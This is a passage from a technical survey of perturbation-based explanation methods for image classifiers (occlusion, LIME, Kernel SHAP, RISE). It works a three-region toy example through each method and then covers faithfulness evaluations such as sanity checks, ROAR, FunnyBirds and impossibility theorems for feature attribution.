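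FA-CNN loses little accuracy. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reached 81.8%, compared with 77.7% for a ResNet-18 trained in the same simple way and 83.4% for one trained with the standard procedure. Its map has the same coarse resolution as Grad-CAM's. The map's values cannot be negative, so it cannot mark regions that count against a class, which Farvardin and Chapman list as a limitation. Slower methods based on masking did mark such regions in a photograph of a shipping crate next to a rubbish bin.

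## Linear models fitted to masked images

The heat maps in the previous section require access to a network's gradients or activations. Masking part of an image and checking how the score changes requires only the network's outputs, so the method is model-agnostic. It also measures the effect of removing that part entirely, whereas a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

### Covering one patch at a time

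In the simplest version, occlusion, a program covers one patch of the image with a grey square, runs the result through the network, and records how far the class score drops. It repeats this at every position, and the drops form a heat map.

Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion to test whether their network recognised objects or relied on the surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when a square covered the dog's face, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". In another photograph, which showed a dog and people, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the people's faces, but the class probability depended on the dog. The pattern that activates a filter most strongly therefore does not always decide the classification.

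A 64×64 square that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 × 21 = 441 positions on a 224×224 image, and each requires a run of the network. The main weakness of occlusion is that it misses redundant evidence. In the three-region example, masking the face leaves the score at 5, masking the tail leaves it at 5, and masking the grass lowers it to 4. The attributions are (0, 0, 1), the same as the gradient, so the dog appears irrelevant. Only a mask that hides both the face and the tail shows that the dog matters. An image cut into 60 regions has 1,770 pairs of regions and about 10¹⁸ possible masks, too many to try, so other methods use a random sample of them.

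### LIME for images

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known of these methods, LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a linear surrogate to the network's scores for randomly masked copies of one image:

1. Cut the image into d regions of similar colour, called superpixels. A photograph typically has 60 to 100.
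2. Draw a random list z of d ones and zeros. Keep the regions marked 1 and replace the others with a baseline, by default each region's own average colour.
3. Run the masked image through the network and record the class score, f(z). Ribeiro and colleagues used the class probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, by default until there are 1,000 masked images.
5. Give each masked image a weight π(z) that is larger the closer it is to the original.
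6. Fit the linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d to the scores, and highlight the regions with the largest positive coefficients.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where the sum is over the masked images and Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most K non-zero coefficients. Their program first chose K regions with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fitted the coefficients of those regions by least squares. The current software uses ridge regression instead, which shrinks all the coefficients slightly but rarely makes any of them zero.

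The original formula for the weights was π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original image and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, write out the version in the software. If a fraction t of the regions is masked, the weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²), with a default width ν of 0.25.

The word "local" in the method's name is somewhat misleading for images. The software masks each region with a probability of one half, so with 60 regions, nearly all the samples have between 20 and 40 masked. An image with half its regions masked still has a weight of 0.50 in the fit. Hardly any of the samples resemble the photograph itself, so the surrogate describes how the network behaves on heavily damaged copies of it. The original procedure first chose at random how many regions to mask, which produced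 a larger number of lightly masked images.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. No list of present and absent regions can explain a network that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. If the network is strongly non-linear even near the image, there may also be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the masked samples and showing the result to the user.

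### The neighbourhood decides the explanation

The three-region example is small enough to compare different choices of masked images exactly. One choice is the original and the three images that have a single region masked. Their scores are 5, 5, 5 and 4, and the linear model 4 + c fits all four perfectly, with an R² of 1. Its coefficients are (0, 0, 1), the same values that occlusion gives. But it predicts 4 for the fully masked image, which scores 0.

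Now fit all eight images with equal weights. Each coefficient is then the average score with the region present minus the average score with it masked. The four images with the face score 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the four without it score 0, 4, 1 and 5, so the coefficient of the face is 4.5 − 2.5 = 2. The full model is

g = 1 + 2a + 2b + c.

Each of the linear model's eight predictions is off by 1. The squared errors add up to 8 and the squared distances of the scores from their mean of 3.5 add up to 26, so R² is 1 − 8/26 = 0.69. For the original image, the model predicts 6 instead of 5.

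LIME's weights give results between these two. The table shows the exact fits, without a penalty or any sampling noise.

| Images in the fit | Face | Tail | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and three single-region masks | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All eight, LIME weights, width 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| All eight, LIME weights, default width 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| All eight, equal weights | 2 | 2 | 1 |

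The network is the same in every row. With the default width, a reader would probably conclude that it relies on the grass about as much as on the face. With the narrower neighbourhood, the face looks almost irrelevant, and with equal weights it ranks above the grass. A LIME explanation is incomplete unless it includes the width and how the masks were sampled.

More samples would not solve the problem, because no additive model can express "face or tail". Adding the face raises the network's output by 4 points if the tail is absent and by nothing if it is present, whereas an additive model has to give the face the same effect in both cases. Any additive model must therefore be wrong by at least 1 point on some image.

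The same thing happens with real photographs. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) applied LIME to a picture that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. The two most important regions had coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first region visible, the probability was already 77%. Revealing the second raised it by 4 percentage points, rather than the 30 that the linear model implies. They replace the linear model with a small decision tree, which can represent this kind of redundancy.

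### Shapley values as a weighted regression

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights are a matter of guesswork. They proposed deriving the weights from properties that an explanation should have, and this leads to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. With M regions, and f(S) for the score when only the regions in the set S are present, the Shapley value of region i is

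φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum is over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The factorials have a simple meaning. Start from the fully masked image, reveal the regions in a random order, and record how much the score changes when region i appears. The Shapley value is the average change over all orders.

In the three-region example, the face adds 4 points in the half of the orders where it appears before the tail and nothing in the other half, so its Shapley value is 2. The tail's value is also 2. The grass always adds 1, so its value is 1. The three values add up to 5, the difference between the scores of the original and the fully masked image.

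Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions plus the score of the fully masked image equal the score of the original image. A feature already missing from the original image gets zero. If a network changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before, whichever other regions are masked, the region's attribution does not fall.

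The formula is expensive to use directly, but the same numbers come out of a weighted linear fit, which Lundberg and Lee call Kernel SHAP. (SHAP stands for Shapley additive explanations.) An image with s of its M regions present has the weight

k(M, s) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of M. The weight is infinite for s = 0 and s = M, so the linear model has to match the network exactly on the fully masked image and on the original. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes that software can approximate this with a large constant, such as a million.

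For three regions, k(3, 1) and k(3, 2) are both 1/3, so the other six images have equal weights. The two exact matches fix the intercept at 0 and the sum of the coefficients at 5. The face and the tail are interchangeable, so call both of their coefficients x, which leaves 5 − 2x for the grass. The errors on the six images are then:

| Regions present | Score | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
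| Face, or tail | 4 | x | 4 − x (twice) |
| Grass | 1 | 5 − 2x | 2x − 4 |
| Face and tail | 4 | 2x | 4 − 2x |
| Face and grass, or tail and grass | 5 | 5 − x | x (twice) |

The sum of squares is 2(4 − x)² + 2(2x − 4)² + 2x². Its derivative, 24x − 48, is zero at x = 2, which gives (2, 2, 1) again.

These coefficients match those of the equal-weight fit, but the intercept is 0 instead of 1. Over all eight images, R² falls from 0.69 to 0.38, because forcing the model to match the two extreme images exactly makes it worse on the others. So the explanation with the best theoretical properties is not the most faithful linear model. The two fits have the same coefficients only because no more than two regions interact here. If any one of three regions were enough for the 4 points, each would have a Shapley value of 1.33 and an equal-weight coefficient of 1.

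With many regions, Kernel SHAP and LIME concentrate on very different images. For 60 regions, Kernel SHAP gives all the images with one visible region a combined weight of 1, and all those with 30 visible regions only 0.07. Almost all of LIME's samples have around 30 visible regions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) confirmed that the choice of weights substantially changes how a non-linear effect is divided among the features.

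An exact calculation for 60 regions is impossible, so Kernel SHAP also works with a sample of the masks. In the 2016 paper, regression estimated the Shapley values for decision trees much more accurately than averaging over random orders did. Chance still affects the weights, because a mask's weight grows in proportion to the number of times it appears in the sample. Two masks with the same number of visible regions can therefore have quite different weights. The software package described in *shapr* (2025) can correct for this with little extra computation by calculating each weight from the mask's probability of being sampled at least once.

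### Averages instead of a fit, and learned masks

RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation) needs neither superpixels nor a regression. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average score over all random masks that keep it:

importance of p = E[f(x ⊙ m) | m(p) = 1],

where x ⊙ m is the image multiplied by the mask. Each mask starts as a 7×7 grid of random zeros and ones. A program enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it at random, which avoids sharp edges. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, the description as an average is exact only without the smoothing, which produces values between 0 and 1.

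In the three-region example, the averages are (4.5, 4.5, 4). A region with no effect would get 3.5, the average over all masks, so these averages are not contributions, and only the differences between them matter. Subtracting 3.5 from each average and doubling the result gives (2, 2, 1), the coefficients of the equal-weight fit.

Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a photograph of sheep in which a ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suspected that the training data contained few black sheep. They used 8,000 masks per image for ResNet-50 and 4,000 for VGG-16, but the maps were still sometimes noisy, especially when objects varied in size.

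Instead of averaging over random masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a single informative one. They describe two versions:

- Deletion looks for the smallest area whose removal lowers the score, by minimising λ · (masked area) + f.
- Preservation looks for the smallest area that is enough to keep the score high, by minimising λ · (kept area) − f.

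Suppose each of the three regions has an area of 1, λ is 1.5, and regions can only be kept or masked as a whole. Deletion masks both the face and the tail, for a total of 3 + 1 = 4, compared with 5 for the unmasked image. Preservation keeps just the face or just the tail, for a total of 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The two masks show that either part of the dog is enough and that removing the dog requires hiding both, which no list of three coefficients can express.

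The search changes the mask by gradient descent, typically for 300 steps, so in practice it needs access to the network's gradients. It also tends to exploit artefacts like those that activation maximisation produces. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp shapes in the sky when it should have deleted a pole. Fong and Vedaldi used remedies similar to those for activation maximisation: a coarse mask of 28×28 values, a total variation penalty and small random shifts. They also preferred blur to a constant colour because it creates fewer sharp edges.

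### What LIME converges to

LIME's random masks make it hard to tell which properties of an explanation come from the method and which are due to chance. Garreau and Mardaoui removed chance from the question. They proved that, as the number of masked images grows, the coefficients settle on fixed values, and derived a formula for them. For a very wide neighbourhood, in which all images have equal weights, the coefficient of region j is

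2 · (E[f | region j present] − E[f]).

This is the same calculation that turned the RISE averages into (2, 2, 1).

They then checked the formula on functions simple enough to have an obvious correct explanation. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, Σ λᵤxᵤ, the coefficient of a region is the sum of λᵤ · (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ) over its pixels, where x̄ᵤ is the baseline. This is the region's contribution relative to the baseline, and it does not depend on the width. A region that already matches the baseline therefore gets a coefficient of zero, however large its weights are.

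Their other test function returns 1 if all the pixels of a given shape are bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0, as they should. If it extends over p superpixels, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1) when the neighbourhood is wide and the baseline is black. For a shape spread over five superpixels, each coefficient is about 1/16 and their sum is about 0.31, even if one of the five contains only a small part of the shape. The coefficients therefore depend on where the segmentation algorithm draws its boundaries.

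The theorem is of little help in choosing the number of samples because its bound is very pessimistic. The number that guarantees a given precision grows as d⁷ · exp(4/ν²), so doubling the number of regions d multiplies it by 128, and at the default width ν the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. On images of handwritten digits, 1,000 samples were enough to give coefficients close to the predicted ones.

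Garreau and Mardaoui also found that, for a linear function, LIME's coefficient for a region equals the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels. They tested whether this holds approximately for real networks by comparing the five most important regions under each method. They measured overlap as the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a 12-layer CNN on small images, and 0.35 for Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, on ImageNet photographs. An overlap of 0.35 means that two or three of the five regions were the same. A random choice would give 0.05, so the two methods are related, but too weakly for one to replace the other on a large network.

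### Different runs and different regions

Two runs of LIME on the same image use different random masks and can rank the regions differently. How much the rankings differ depends mostly on how the image is divided into regions. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, 2026) tested this on a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms, quickshift (LIME's default) and SLIC, with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. They measured agreement as the average rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means identical rankings.

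| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes and a 10×10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Text boxes and a 30×10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Fewer regions mean fewer coefficients to estimate, which explains much of the difference. As the grid became finer, R² rose slightly while agreement fell, probably because a model with hundreds of coefficients can fit the noise in its samples. More masked images also improve agreement, but divisions with many regions need far more of them. A coarse grid, however, cannot locate anything smaller than a sixteenth of the page. Even with the best regions, the linear model leaves more than 40% of the variation in the network's output unexplained.

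A poor choice of regions can also hide a network's reliance on a shortcut. Many pages in this dataset carry identification codes specific to one type of document, and earlier work had found that classifiers lose a lot of accuracy when the codes are hidden. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages. With text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code as most important on 15 of them. With the standard SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39.

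*LIMEcraft* (2021) lets the user outline the regions in medical images and images of partly hidden objects. A doctor can draw a skin lesion as one region instead of accepting the pieces the algorithm produces. This takes time and requires some idea of what might matter, so a user who doesn't suspect that the identification code affects the prediction will not draw a box around it.

On everyday photographs, the most important regions are fairly stable from one run of LIME to the next. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the rankings of the top ten regions. The average agreement was 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure leaves out the less important regions, whose order is much more likely to be random, so the 0.89 is not directly comparable with the 0.43 for scanned pages.

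Stability is useful, but it doesn't make an explanation correct. Occlusion uses no random numbers, so it gives (0, 0, 1) for the three-region example every time.

### What an absent region should look like

All of these methods assume that masking a region removes information and does nothing else. But a CNN needs a value for every pixel, so the masked region has to be filled with something. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 classified the results as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of the mask. Across many ImageNet photographs, random black patches pushed the predictions towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the predictions had little to do with the original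 object, and LIME typically masks half of the image.

Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They measured its effect on LIME by explaining the same predictions with eight fill colours. For the ResNet-50, the most important regions under one colour agreed with those under another hardly more than randomly selected regions would. This is more serious than disagreement between runs, because taking more samples cannot reduce it.

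Each kind of fill has its own drawbacks. A region's average colour hides very little if the region was nearly uniform, and it preserves the outlines between regions. The 77% that the network gave to a single visible region of the Eskimo dog picture depended on the average-colour fill. When Sokol and Flach filled the rest of the image with black instead, the network favoured "Siberian husky". Black and grey create sharp artificial edges, while blur leaves coarse shapes that the network may still recognise. Lindl and colleagues tried eight rules for choosing a fill colour on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and LIME did not identify the plaster as the most important region under any of them.

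Shapley values have the same problem because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* emphasises, Kernel SHAP is only as good as the scores of the masked images used in the regression. Lundberg and Lee define the score for a set of visible features as the network's average output over the plausible values of the hidden features, given the visible ones. Replacing a region with an average colour matches this definition only if the features are independent and the network is linear, but features in photographs aren't independent and CNNs aren't linear.

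One way to get closer to the definition is inpainting, in which a generative network fills the gap with plausible content. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduced this for LIME under the name LIME-G. Lindl and colleagues used a newer inpainting network, LaMa, and measured the distance between masked images and real photographs using activations deep inside Inception V3. The distance was 31 for LIME's average colours, 57 for their reimplementation of LIME-G and 7 for LaMa, so the older inpainting was less realistic than plain colours. On 100 photographs, cropping the image to the regions highlighted by LaMa-based LIME preserved the network's classification somewhat better than cropping it to those highlighted by standard LIME.

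Filling masked regions with LaMa had modest drawbacks. An explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4, and agreement between runs fell from 0.89 to 0.85, partly because what LaMa puts into a region depends on which other regions are masked.

A good inpainting network can also undo the masking. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, LaMa used a few leftover pixels around the edges to draw them back in. Extending each mask by 3 to 8 pixels prevented this. But sometimes the rest of the picture reveals what is missing. If a visible dog's body leads the inpainting network to draw a new face, the classifier's score barely changes, and the explanation assigns the original face almost no importance even if the classifier relied on it.

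Another approach is to change the classifier. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches missing, which greatly reduced the bias. Retraining requires the training data and a lot of computing time, and the explanations then describe the retrained network rather than the original. Vision transformers are a simpler solution because they can run with some of an image's patches left out, so no fill colour is needed. Their predictions stay sensible even when much of the image is missing.

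Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the network's outputs without changing the network. Their method, MCal, replaces the vector s of class scores for a masked image with Ws + b. It learns the matrix W and vector b from pairs of masked and unmasked images, so that the corrected prediction for the masked image matches the network's original prediction for the unmasked one. Because the problem is convex, training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

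To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compared how often the network predicted each class with and without masking. On chest X-rays, MCal reduced this measure from 0.17 to 0.009. Retraining reduced it only to 0.027, but did better than MCal on brain scans. The image tests used a vision transformer, so the results may not carry over to CNNs. The correction has m² + m parameters for m classes, or about a million for ImageNet. Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can overfit when there are many classes.

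MCal's training target is also questionable, because it is the original class for every masked image, even when the mask hides the only evidence for that class. A correction this simple cannot restore the evidence missing from a particular image, but it can shift the scores that LIME uses, so LIME's coefficients then describe the network and the correction together.

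## How well heat maps describe the network and help people

In the three-region example, the gradient gives all the importance to the grass, while integrated gradients rank the dog above it. Anyone can check both results against the eight possible scores and see what each one measures. A real CNN has too many cases to list, so nobody knows what its correct heat map looks like, and researchers have to test heat maps indirectly.

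Most of these tests are meant to measure faithfulness, the counterpart of a surrogate's fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines it as whether an attribution reflects what the model does, rather than what a person would do with the same image, and notes that researchers measure it in several non-equivalent ways. One measure only checks that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the image and the baseline. Integrated gradients and Shapley values pass this check by construction, so passing it is not evidence in their favour.

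### Randomising the network

An edge detector outlines the objects in any photograph without using a network at all, and its output can look very much like a heat map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, concluded that a convincing picture is poor evidence for a method. A heat map that helps people find faults in a network has to change when the network changes, and they tested this in two ways:

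- In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and continuing block by block to the input. After each step, they compared the new heat map with the original.
- In the label test, they trained a second copy of the network on the same images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of its training images but could only guess on new ones. They then compared the two networks' heat maps.

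Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the weight test their maps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation with the original attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers. But when they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible with several blocks randomised. With a black baseline, both methods assign zero to black pixels whatever the weights are, so a white digit on black always stands out.

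Even plain gradients can trace edges in an untrained network. In a network with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform area, this pattern is the same at every pixel, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and again found that maps from unmodified gradients change, as do those from DeepLIFT. The test is now routine in applied work, such as *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies crop diseases, and *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026).

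Failing the test may mean less than it seems, however. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the task confounds the comparison, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher explains. If a picture contains nothing but a digit, the correct map highlights the digit. A random network also responds to the digit, since there is nothing else to respond to, so the two maps can match even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct map should look different from a random network's:

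- One network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing.
- Two networks saw digits with an added shape. One had to name the digit and the other the shape.
- One network saw pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label.

In all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. When the picture contained two objects, it highlighted the one that decided the label, as plain gradients did. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) accepts the argument and adds that a failed test applies only to the combination of method, network and task that was tested.

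Yona and Greenfeld rely on example maps, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation does not ignore the weights altogether. The maps do not show that the method can explain why a network chose one class over another. The experiments compare different networks, not different classes in the same network, and in the photograph pairs only one of the two objects belonged to a class the network could predict.

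### Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

A more direct test is to delete pixels in order of importance and record the class score. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. The three-region example shows that these tests can prefer different rankings:

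| Order | Scores during deletion | Area | Scores during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, tail, grass | 5, 5, 1, 0 | 8.5 | 0, 4, 4, 5 | 10.5 |
| Face, grass, tail | 5, 5, 4, 0 | 11.5 | 0, 4, 5, 5 | 11.5 |
| Grass, face, tail | 5, 4, 4, 0 | 10.5 | 0, 1, 5, 5 | 8.5 |

Integrated gradients (top row) gives the best order for deletion. The order in the middle row is best for insertion but worst for deletion. A random order has an average area of 10.2 in both tests. The gradient's order, which puts the grass first, does worse than chance in both, even though the gradient is exact for small changes.

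Results on real images vary just as much. In the sign language study, deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order. Inserting them gave 0.888, compared with 0.605. In *AgroVisNet*, the best map reached 0.932 on insertion, but a random order reached 0.902. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measured how well the prediction on chest X-rays recovers as more of the image becomes visible. A random mask scored 0.683 and Grad-CAM only 0.594, although Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that such results are sensitive to the size of the deleted patches, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted or the true class.

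A score may also fall because of missingness bias, the distortion that the fill itself causes. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate this effect from a real loss of evidence with a procedure they call ROAR, for remove and retrain:

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
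3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the heat maps.

An ordinary ResNet-50 was 76.7% accurate on ImageNet. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, its accuracy dropped to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore happened because the images looked unfamiliar to the network, not because information was missing.

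Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five new networks for each setting. Removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered the new networks' accuracy less than removing random pixels did. A simple edge filter did at least as well as these methods, and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random. The only methods far better than random were two variants of SmoothGrad. One squares the values before averaging them over noisy copies of the image, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

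The most popular heat maps did worse than guessing in this test, partly because of how the signs of their values were treated. Squaring the values, which also ranks strongly negative pixels as important, moved all three basic methods slightly above random.

A larger problem is that ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Suppose a network recognises dogs by their faces, and its heat maps correctly highlight the faces. A new network trained on dogs without faces can learn to use the tails, so its accuracy may hardly fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide the importance of pixels. They remove pixels in several stages partly to detect this redundancy, which would show up as a sudden drop in accuracy.

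ROAR also gives blurry maps better scores. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a dataset of bird photos without using a heat map. The retrained network was 71% accurate when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28% accurate when they removed one random rectangle. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but not a large block.

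Song and colleagues then blurred existing heat maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce ROAR's distortions, had the same bias: blurring improved its results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

They also give an extreme example with two pixels, in which the label is the value of the first. Suppose the heat maps highlight the first pixel for half of all networks and the second for the other half. Removing the highlighted pixel then leaves the label readable half the time. If every map highlighted the first pixel instead, the retrained network could only guess. This would be a perfect ROAR result, but the map would be the same for every network and so contain no information about any of them.

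*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps raised their ROAR results to the level of Grad-CAM's. The same effect may explain part of the success of VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, which tended to remove whole objects. Hooker and colleagues' ranking of the methods is therefore much less certain than their case against deletion without retraining, which still holds, as does the need to compare every method with a random ranking.

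### Artificial birds with known parts

Another way to avoid unfamiliar images is to train the network on incomplete ones. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. A program renders the birds and can leave out any part without leaving a hole in the picture. Many of the training images also have parts missing, so a picture of a bird without a beak is similar to those the network was trained on.

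Hesse and colleagues scored explanations from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

- Completeness is high if the parts marked as important are enough to preserve the prediction and removing them changes it. Marking unimportant parts lowers the score.
- Correctness compares the attribution of each part with the drop in the class score when that part alone is missing. It is a rescaled rank correlation, so 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means the same order.
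- Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two different classes each highlight the parts that belong to that class. Guessing gives 0.5.

The table shows the results for two CNNs, with VGG-16 first and ResNet-50 second.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.55 | 0.93 / 0.78 |
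| RISE | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.56 | 0.83 / 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.84 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.80 |
| LIME | 0.91 / 0.86 | not defined | not defined |

LIME has no values for the last two qualities because Hesse and colleagues used a version that only marks regions as important or unimportant.

The better methods were good at finding the important parts but poor at ranking them. On ResNet-50, the correctness scores correspond to rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.18. The order of the methods also changed with the network. Grad-CAM had the highest correctness on VGG-16 but was close to useless for ranking parts on ResNet-50, so a good result on one CNN is weak evidence that a method will work on another. BagNet had the best overall score, an average of 0.90, but heat maps suit this CNN unusually well because it classifies small patches separately and adds up the evidence.

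The correctness score has a weakness because it removes one part at a time. In the three-region example, this gives drops of (0, 0, 1). The gradient matches these drops and would score 1, while integrated gradients give (2, 2, 1), which reverses the order, and would score 0. The birds have similar redundancy, since only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations are species and a few parts are often enough to identify one. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect this assumption rather than a fault in the heat maps.

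### When explanations disagree

Someone using a heat map in practice usually has no such dataset, only several maps that may contradict each other. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022), 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Garreau and Mardaoui found an example in a CNN, Inception V3, where LIME and integrated gradients overlapped weakly.

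Disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is wrong. Methods that agree on linear functions can disagree when image regions interact, because each has its own rule for dividing the shared effect. A large disagreement can therefore be a useful warning that no single list of attributions will describe the network well.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree more. That might make a new network easier to explain, but it doesn't help explain one already in use. Two methods can also agree when both fail to show what matters, as the gradient and occlusion do when they assign the dog no importance.

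Heat maps can also differ because networks differ. If a dog's face and tail nearly always appear together, two training runs may produce equally accurate networks, one relying more on the face and the other more on the tail. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking has to put the face first for one network and the tail first for the other, whereas a stable ranking has to be the same for both. Leaving the face and tail unranked avoids this conflict but makes the ranking incomplete. The proof is computer-checked and applies to any kind of model. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a ranking of single pixels is especially likely to depend on the training run.

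### What an attribution cannot reveal

Many people read a positive attribution as meaning that more of a feature would raise the score, and an attribution of zero as meaning that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that neither conclusion is safe for a large group of methods. The theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature moves a small distance from its present value, and it has four premises:

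1. The method is complete: its attributions add up to the change from the (average) baseline output.
2. The method is linear in a specific sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
3. The baseline includes values outside the small range in question. A black baseline does this for any pixel that is not nearly black.
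4. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy the first two premises. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete in this sense, so the theorem does not cover them.

A single pixel is enough to show how the proof works. Let its brightness be 0.8 and the baseline 0, and ask what happens between 0.7 and 0.9. Here are three possible networks, with straight lines between the values shown:

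| Network | Output at 0 | at 0.7 | at 0.8 | at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Falling | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
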